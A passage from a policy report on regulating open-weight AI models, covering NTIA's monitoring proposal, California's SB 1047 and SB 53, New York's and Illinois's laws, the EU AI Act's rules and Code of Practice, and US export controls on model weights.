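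NTIA also argued that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge whether a ban was justified. It recognised a weakness in this argument, which is that if the evidence comes from studying published models, proof of a serious danger may arrive only after it is too late to withhold the weights. It therefore proposed studying closed models as an early warning, on the assumption that open models would have the same abilities within months or years.

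### The plan to collect, evaluate and act

NTIA wanted the government to begin by collecting evidence. It called for standard methods for testing and auditing models, with audits and disclosures compulsory where appropriate, including for closed models. Officials would decide which models needed testing before their developers published the weights. They would also keep a list of possible risks, even unlikely ones, with indicators to watch, thresholds for concern, and possible responses for each.

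The indicators would cover both models, such as their ability to act on the outside world or how often they invent facts, and society, such as how many people use a system or how easily people can buy materials for a weapon. NTIA warned against relying on model size alone. Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, falls outside the executive order's definition, yet it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

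The agency emphasized the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability's arrival in leading closed models and its arrival in open ones. A government that wants to restrict a dangerous ability has to act within that time, which can be short. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biology knowledge. OpenAI released o3, its leading closed reasoning model, in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August, so officials would have had about four months to respond to the ability measured by that test.

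An appendix uses a grid to show how thresholds might work for the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon. One axis is how much education someone would need to make the weapon with a model's help, and the other is how hard the materials are to get. For each combination, the grid lists options: limit access to certain models, including their weights; limit access to the materials; or add security controls when customers fine-tune closed models on sensitive data.

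| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | No action |
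| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

The column for people with doctorates does not include limits on models. The example concerns models that enable more people to make a weapon, and NTIA treated the design of new weapons by skilled scientists as a separate risk. Where the law already tightly controls the materials, limits on models are the only option left for stopping amateurs.

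NTIA offered the grid as an illustration, and it would need much more detail in practice. For example, it does not specify how many hobbyists must succeed before officials decide that a model has enabled hobbyists. The 2025 laboratory trial shows why that matters, since it had too few successes to settle whether AI helped.

If a risk crossed its threshold and substantially outweighed the benefits, the government could require a licence before release, allow public access only through the developer's servers, or order websites not to host the weights. NTIA also advised officials to consider measures other than restricting model weights, such as controls on materials or better email filters, which might reduce the risk at less cost. It acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks.

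### When small increases add up

OpenAI's gpt-oss researchers and the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 both warn that judging each release by its marginal risk can allow a series of small increases that together lead to disaster. The report calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. In the invented example, the new model added 2 successes per 1,000 to what an older open model had made possible. If ten models in a row each added 2, the number of successes would rise from 10 to 30, although no single release looked alarming.

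A company that compares its model with its rivals' may weaken its safeguards because a rival has done so. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that total risk may then rise even if the models are equally dangerous, because accidents such as harmful medical advice increase with the number of users. One company's decision could also lead many others to lower their standards at once. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* applies a similar criticism to OpenAI's reasons for releasing gpt-oss. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable safety evaluations, and any later developer could compare its model with those.

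A LessWrong post, *Marginal Risk is BS*, goes further and rejects the idea that a developer may excuse its own contribution to a risk because others would create the risk anyway. It argues that with only about three to ten frontier developers, even an equal share of a very large risk would be large, and that developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks altogether. This is a strong objection to a company that uses marginal risk as a moral defence, but a weaker one to NTIA, which was asking what a government restriction would achieve.

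The *International AI Safety Report* keeps marginal risk as a measure but adds a fixed limit on total risk. Companies or regulators would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then judge each release against that limit. If the limit in the example were 20 successes per 1,000, the first five models would pass and the sixth would fail. Better defences could lower the number of successes and allow the release of more capable models.

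This requires a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a comparison with the world before modern AI from a comparison with the most dangerous models now available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which one they use. Comparing a model with those already public shows how much withholding it would help, while comparing it with the world before modern AI shows how much danger has built up, and therefore how much a government should spend on defences such as screening DNA orders.

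According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. The paper recommends the most intensive testing for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones. NTIA's early-warning method would be least useful for these models, because no closed model would have shown their new abilities first.

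### The AI Action Plan and the missing thresholds

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended its requirement that developers report safety test results to the government. In July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which moved federal policy from monitoring open models towards promoting them. The plan left decisions about release to developers and proposed to widen access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It also gave NTIA the new task of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The administration expected open models to become global standards for business and research, and for strategic reasons it wanted those models to be American.

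The plan did keep some government testing. It directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to study Chinese ones. In September 2025 the center published a comparison of DeepSeek's open-weight models with leading American models. NTIA had wanted this kind of evidence for estimating the runway.

NTIA also proposed a list of risks, each with a threshold and possible responses, to connect test results to decisions, but the government does not appear to have published one. Agencies may have internal versions, but developers cannot plan around thresholds they have not seen. The timing was also poor, because in the month of the Action Plan OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, the sort of warning from a closed model that NTIA had wanted officials to prepare for. When attitudes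 in Washington toward Chinese open-weight models changed in 2026, there was still no public federal threshold for judging them.

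## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

While NTIA was preparing its advice to monitor open weights, California's legislators were considering mandatory safety rules for developers of the largest models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the rules as SB 1047 in February 2024. Both houses passed the bill that August by roughly three to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Much of the argument about the bill concerned open weights, although it did not ban them. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that avoid this dispute by requiring developers to disclose how they manage risks.

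### What SB 1047 required

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to a "covered model", one whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At the H100 speed used earlier for breakout time, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $174 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. If rents halved, the same training run would cost about $87 million, and the model would fall outside the bill. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but it could have adjusted the $100 million threshold only for inflation. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model in 2024, would have fallen below the compute threshold.

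The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", of which it listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime for a person;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

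SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties." It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's work had not materially contributed to.

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harms, including those that might follow from later modifications, and when it would order a shutdown. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm from the model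 or versions derived from it. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents.

Only the state's Attorney General could sue developers under these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

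### Why open-weight developers felt threatened

The rule against unreasonable risk applied equally to open and closed models, but it was much harder for developers of open weights to satisfy. Suppose a covered model could help a novice make a weapon once its refusals were removed. A company selling access could argue that its filters and monitoring reduced the risk to a reasonable level, but a company that published the weights would have neither safeguard, and strangers could cheaply remove the refusals. The bill would in effect have banned publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model. A developer could still have published a less capable one after careful testing, much as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss.

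If someone used an altered copy of a model in an attack, the developer would have been liable only if the Attorney General showed that it had broken a duty, for example by failing to test altered versions before release. To judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how thoroughly it investigated the risks and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. Courts are familiar with this kind of test, but none had applied it to a published model, and a cautious company might have kept its weights private to avoid being the first case.

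Other clauses also fitted closed models better. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, where possible, to make the actions of derived models traceable to those models, which is difficult when copies run on private machines. Developers could not pass their liability to users by contract, so a licence making downloaders responsible for misuse would not have protected the publisher. The security clause also called for protections against "unsafe post-training modifications" of the model. It was unclear whether the clause's closing words, "controlled by the developer", applied to the original model or only to its derivatives. If they applied only to derivatives, no publisher of weights could have met the requirement.

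### What the amendments changed

The shutdown duty attracted some of the strongest criticism, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people hold. Senator Scott Wiener narrowed the wording during 2024, and the final bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model and any derivatives that the developer controls. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), an August statement from his office, described it as the ability to shut down a model "in your possession". This fully answered the objection that the duty was impossible, but did nothing about copies already in circulation. A separate clause required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. The clause did not specify when operators should do so, but people running published models on such clusters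 could still worry about it.

At first, the bill set no point at which responsibility for a heavily altered model passed from its original developer to whoever altered it. Later versions set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, above which whoever did the fine-tuning became the developer of a new covered model. In the version that the California State Assembly analysed, the threshold included no minimum cost. The August amendments added one of $10 million, which no agency could change, according to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Researchers and small companies that adapted a published model would therefore have had no duties as developers.

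The $10 million threshold protected people who modify models, but the most vocal objection came from those who publish them. Stripping a model's safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have had to consider before release that someone might do it.

The final text of SB 1047 counts a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the rent assumed above, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $52 million, so the definition, read literally, covers fine-tuning that costs between $10 million and $52 million but not fine-tuning that costs less. The legislators probably did not intend this. The gap would not have freed developers from responsibility for cheaply fine-tuned copies, because the testing duty covered modifications by any means, expressly including the removal of safeguards,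 and critical harms included those that the original model had "materially enabled".

The third dispute was over whether developers could go to prison. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the March 2024 version of the bill, under which developers would have certified their compliance to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. Critics exaggerated when they warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse a model. Perjury means stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. Still, developers could reasonably fear having to defend a technical judgement in a criminal court.

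In August, legislators removed the perjury clause. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that developers would instead submit statements without the same legal weight, though a chief technology officer or a more senior executive still had to sign each one. The bill then contained only civil penalties, so the objection about prison no longer applied. The same amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) explains that they also replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", an established standard in American law.

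### Supporters and opponents

Meta, which had built its AI strategy on publishing the Llama models, argued that the bill would discourage open releases by holding developers responsible for uses they could not control. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, campaigned against it on behalf of start-ups. The firm had also invested in World Labs, the start-up of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and pioneer of image recognition. Li wrote in August that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might switch off. By then, amendments had limited the shutdown requirement to copies within the developer's control. Her objection to liability for other people's misuse was stronger, because the amendments only partly addressed it.

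Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They thought the evidence for extreme risks was thin and that the bill would hurt open-source development. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. OpenAI, which then had little stake in open weights, warned instead that companies might leave California to escape the burden (Fortune, 2024). That threat was weak, because the bill applied to covered models available in the state wherever their developers were based. Wiener pointed out that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any particular provision.

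Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and in an August letter with two other professors they called it the minimum needed for effective regulation. Elon Musk endorsed it two days before the Assembly vote, writing that California "should probably pass" it. The rules could soon have applied to his own company, xAI, which was training large models and had published the weights of one, Grok-1, that March.

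Anthropic changed its position as the bill changed. In July it said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it, including by removing the new regulator and focusing penalties on actual harm. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, but not all. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. Anthropic kept its own weights private, so the bill's remaining difficulties for open models would have affected it little.

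### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) did not mention open weights and objected mainly to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a risky setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

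These objections call for different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, the law should cover more of them, while the complaint about basic functions is a reason to regulate particular uses rather than the model itself. Regulating uses works poorly for weapons uplift, because a person who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using it in a setting that a regulator would have labelled high-risk in advance.

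Newsom accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to act without Congress, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the bill only required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That description leaves out the bill's ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but it fairly summarizes what California adopted a year later. In a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a dangerous gamble because threats from AI might appear quickly.

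### SB 53: disclosure instead of a release test

Newsom asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to recommend a better approach. Their 2025 report emphasised transparency, and Wiener built its findings into a new bill, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

*SB 53* (2025) keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the $100 million test. Any developer of a model above this threshold must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions before or when deploying it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. They must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using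 their models internally. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. This duty has limited practical value for published weights, because developers can only report incidents they discover, and they cannot see what happens on other people's machines.

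SB 53 applies to developers that publish weights, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification, copying". But it sets no test that a model must pass before release, requires no shutdown capability, and imposes no liability for modified versions. Its security provision covers only "unreleased" weights. A person who fine-tunes a published frontier model does not take on the original developer's duties unless that person's own computing also passes the threshold. The question of who is responsible for how a modified copy behaves had remained difficult through several rounds of amendments to SB 1047, and SB 53 settles it mainly by making nobody responsible.

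The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a limit that legislators reduced from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. That limit is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains and publishes a frontier model must issue a report but faces no fine under that clause if it does not. Anthropic supported SB 53, while two technology industry groups opposed it.

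### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models made by distillation (training a smaller model on the output of a larger one), namely those costing at least $5 million, according to JD Supra. The bill could therefore have applied to cheap open-weight models that a compute threshold misses.

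Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) contains neither provision and follows SB 53 closely, including its definition of deployment. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum civil penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

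Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026, with the same definition of deployment and the same maximum civil penalties as New York. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and the penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day. Published frameworks and annual independent audits become compulsory for these developers in January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audits as the main step beyond the other two laws.

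Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and its auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to test fine-tuned versions before publishing weights, but does not decide whether the release was safe.

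| Law | May a developer publish weights? | Incident reports | Outside audits | Maximum penalty for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Not if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | 72 hours | Annual, from 2026 | Civil: 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages |
| SB 53 (2025) | Yes, with the required disclosures | 15 days | None | Civil: $1 million per violation |
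| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes, with the required disclosures | 72 hours | None | Civil: $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (from 2027) | Yes, with the required disclosures | 72 hours | Annual, from 2028 | Civil: $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a national standard in practice, since frontier model developers operate in all three states. Several bills in Congress would override them.

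For open weights, this standard depends heavily on what each large developer writes in its own framework. If the framework rules out publishing a model that reaches a certain level of danger, publishing one anyway is a violation. But the developer may revise the framework first, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that never made such a promise can legally publish a dangerous model under all three laws, as long as it describes its risk assessments honestly.

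## The EU AI Act's rules for open models

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. If a model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk", its developer must describe it honestly and reduce that risk, whether the developer sells access or publishes the weights. For other general-purpose models, the Act requires less of developers who publish weights than of those who keep them private.

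### The open-source exemption

The AI Act can apply to models that are given away. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that supplies a model in the course of a commercial activity places it on the market even if nobody pays. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek can therefore have duties under the Act when they post weights for free download.

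To qualify for lighter treatment, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a model's licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines also require that the developer not monetise the model. A licence like Llama 2's, which restricted the largest companies, would probably not qualify. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

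A developer who qualifies is spared some paperwork. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* lists what the exemption removes and what remains, and Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out the extra duties for systemic risk:

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
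| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate, mitigate, secure and report | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. By the earlier estimates, Llama 3.1 405B is well above the threshold, so Meta gets no exemption for publishing its weights. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the threshold compute, so DeepSeek could claim the exemption if the licence met the conditions. The power to designate smaller models is important because efficient designs like DeepSeek's could otherwise let capable open models avoid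 all four of the heavier duties.

Both of these models also have extra time to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the deadline for models released before August 2025 is 2 August 2027.

### Duties before release

The Act states the four heavier duties in general terms. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a detailed way to meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a signatory has complied with the Act.

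Before a company that has signed the Code publishes the weights of a model above the threshold, it must write a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers, states which protections each tier requires, and estimates when the company will reach the next tier. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days. During development, the company runs quick tests at trigger points chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute.

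Before release, the company carries out a full assessment in four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks, including the four that every signatory must consider.
2. Analyse each one with tests of the model, risk scenarios and outside information.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in the framework.
4. If they are not, add protections and repeat the assessment.

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the company must reduce unacceptable risks to an acceptable level before proceeding. This gives the EU a release test, which California, New York and Illinois all left out of their laws. The test is less strict than it sounds because the company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must justify them to the AI Office.

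Samwald and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. NTIA had treated the same gap in the evidence as a reason to keep monitoring open weights without restricting them.

Publishing the weights makes the third step harder to pass. ALLAI lists three examples of suitable protections: filtering the training data, making the model's written reasoning transparent, and staging access to the model. Only data filtering still protects a model once anyone can download it, and users can still supply the missing information themselves. Staging access means starting with vetted users and widening access as evidence of safety accumulates, and the Code's examples include not offering the weights for download at first. A developer can therefore comply by delaying publication. If filtering cannot remove a model's dangerous abilities, delay may be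 the only option that passes.

The security duty is easier to reconcile with open weights, because it applies mainly before release. According to ASIS International, the developer of an unreleased model must keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, prevent unauthorised copying, and restrict physical access to the data centres. Under the Code, these measures end when the developer publishes the weights. A model also needs no such protection if it is less capable than one that people can already download, since stealing it would give a thief nothing new. The duty still matters for a developer that intends to publish, because theft during testing would put the model in circulation before its assessment was complete.

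### Duties after release

Signatories have other duties that continue after a model is on the market, including monitoring it. A developer that publishes the weights loses most of the means to carry out these duties. Because it cannot see private use, it has to rely on reports from users, researchers and journalists, or on what appears in public forums and code repositories.

Reporting serious incidents has the same weakness. Samwald and colleagues warn that relevant information is often scattered and may be lost by the time a developer learns of an incident, so they want developers to keep records from the start. A developer that publishes its weights would have few such records. The Code encourages developers to cooperate with those who modify their models, which could work with a company that has fine-tuned a model for its customers but not with an anonymous downloader.

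Signatories must also review their framework if their safeguards become materially less effective. Once a model has been published, this review can improve only the framework and later releases.

The guidelines also cover modified models. According to CADE, anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of the original's training compute may become a provider with duties of their own. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost roughly $22 million at the chip speed and rental price assumed for SB 1047. Someone who cheaply strips a model's safeguards would therefore take on no duties as its provider, so the original developer has to account for such changes when assessing the model before release.

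A recall is the Commission's strongest remedy and the one least suited to published weights. In September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. A company that sells access to its model can comply by cutting off European customers. Recalling a published model might persuade European companies to stop using it, but private copies would remain.

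### Fines and the first months of enforcement

Companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models face administrative fines, and the Act does not provide for prison. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, even one that gives its weights away and earns almost nothing. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so its maximum would be about $5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

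The Commission has used its powers cautiously so far. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

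As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission acting against a named open-weight developer, European or Chinese. Some of these developers may have received requests, because the Commission did not name the recipients of its requests and the open-source exemption does not cover the training summary. The only companies it is known to have questioned about safety incidents are OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, it asked them how many incidents had occurred, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

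The Commission may still act against open-weight developers, although it took no public action against them in the first four months. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, and after the summer's incidents it had urgent questions for the developers of closed models. Campaigners have also urged it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. In an open letter that Uuk reports, three civil society groups and their allies asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, such as how much compute they used. This would matter for open models too, because a developer that understated its compute could wrongly claim the exemption.

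### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act and must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

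Mistral signed the voluntary code although it had built its reputation on open weights and campaigned against strict rules for models. During the negotiations over the Act in 2023, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products instead of the underlying technology. France, Germany and Italy also opposed binding rules for general-purpose models that November and proposed codes of conduct. The final Act included binding rules, but it exempted most open-source models from some of the paperwork and left much of the detail to the voluntary code.

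Their case for open models was largely about independence. The Centre for Future Generations reports that Mistral presented open weights as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. The argument gained force in June 2026, when the US government briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models, because a downloaded model keeps working after such a decision. At that month's G7 summit, President Emmanuel Macron warned that a country able to switch off access overnight would harm both European customers and the AI companies themselves, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026).

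The same reasoning has led European companies to Chinese models, which are also cheap. Huxiu reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3, and that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software. European governments that want to depend less on American suppliers therefore have a reason to avoid rules that would drive Chinese developers away. But if the Commission enforced the Act's safety duties only against companies that sell access to their models, users could turn to open models that nobody had assessed.

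### The tiered release proposal

The Centre for Future Generations proposes making the choice between open and closed models less stark. It argues that without a common standard, one company can publish a model with abilities that another considers too dangerous to release. In May 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because of possible weapons risks. Two months later, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outscored it on a combined index of general ability. The Centre acknowledges that the index does not measure danger. The comparison therefore does not prove that R1 posed the same risk, but it does show that one company's caution achieves little if others apply different standards.

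Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that a model is safe enough for the degree of access it wants to give:

- Most models would remain free for anyone to download.
- For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already screen applicants in this way.
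- Other researchers could work with a model in a sandbox, without receiving the weights.
- If no form of release were safe, the developer would not release the model at all.

The Centre wants government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, and it suggests that the EU's evaluators design some of these specifically for open-weight models. This is the main difference from the Code, which also accepts staged access but lets each developer propose its own criteria. Common thresholds would make it harder for a company to justify a release by choosing a lenient standard. To set them, however, the institutes would need better evidence than the small and ambiguous trials available so far.

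Verified downloads are the weakest part of the scheme, as the LLaMA leak showed. Stricter screening and security might make a leak less likely, but a single leak is enough to defeat the restriction, and the chance of one grows with every researcher who receives a copy. A sandbox avoids this problem but leaves researchers dependent on whoever runs it. It is probably still the better option for a model whose publication could contribute to a catastrophe, provided that someone other than the developer decides who gets access.

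## US export controls on model weights, 2025 and 2026

Export controls let the US government decide which goods, software and technical information may leave the country, and who may receive them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department applied them to model weights for the first time, but excluded weights that anyone can download. In June 2026 it used export controls in a new way, to stop foreigners from using two closed models that Anthropic ran on its own servers. Neither measure prevented anyone from publishing weights, but both matter for open models because they raised the questions of what counts as exporting a model and when the government may require a licence before a developer shares one.

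### The Diffusion Rule and published weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but in its official summary the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, also announced a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Companies would need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless an exception applied, such as the one for companies based in close allies. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, BIS wanted companies to store the weights of the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security.

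The licence requirement did not apply to published weights. An American company with a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to one customer in India, but not to publish them for the whole world. BIS justified the exclusion by finding that the economic and social benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", as quoted in the LessWrong post *The Open Weight Paradox*. NTIA had reached much the same conclusion six months earlier. The exclusion had little immediate effect, because the largest American open-weight model of the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was well below the threshold.

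BIS also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download the better one. Each advance in open models would therefore have exempted more closed models, and the control would have covered almost none if open models had caught up with the best closed models.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation". It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, so the control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months.

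### The Mythos and Fable order

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the two share the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with safeguards and offered Mythos to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted. It did not release the weights of either.

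A week before the launch, Executive Order 14409 had invited developers to show new models to the government before release, but did not require a licence. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes this "voluntary" framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

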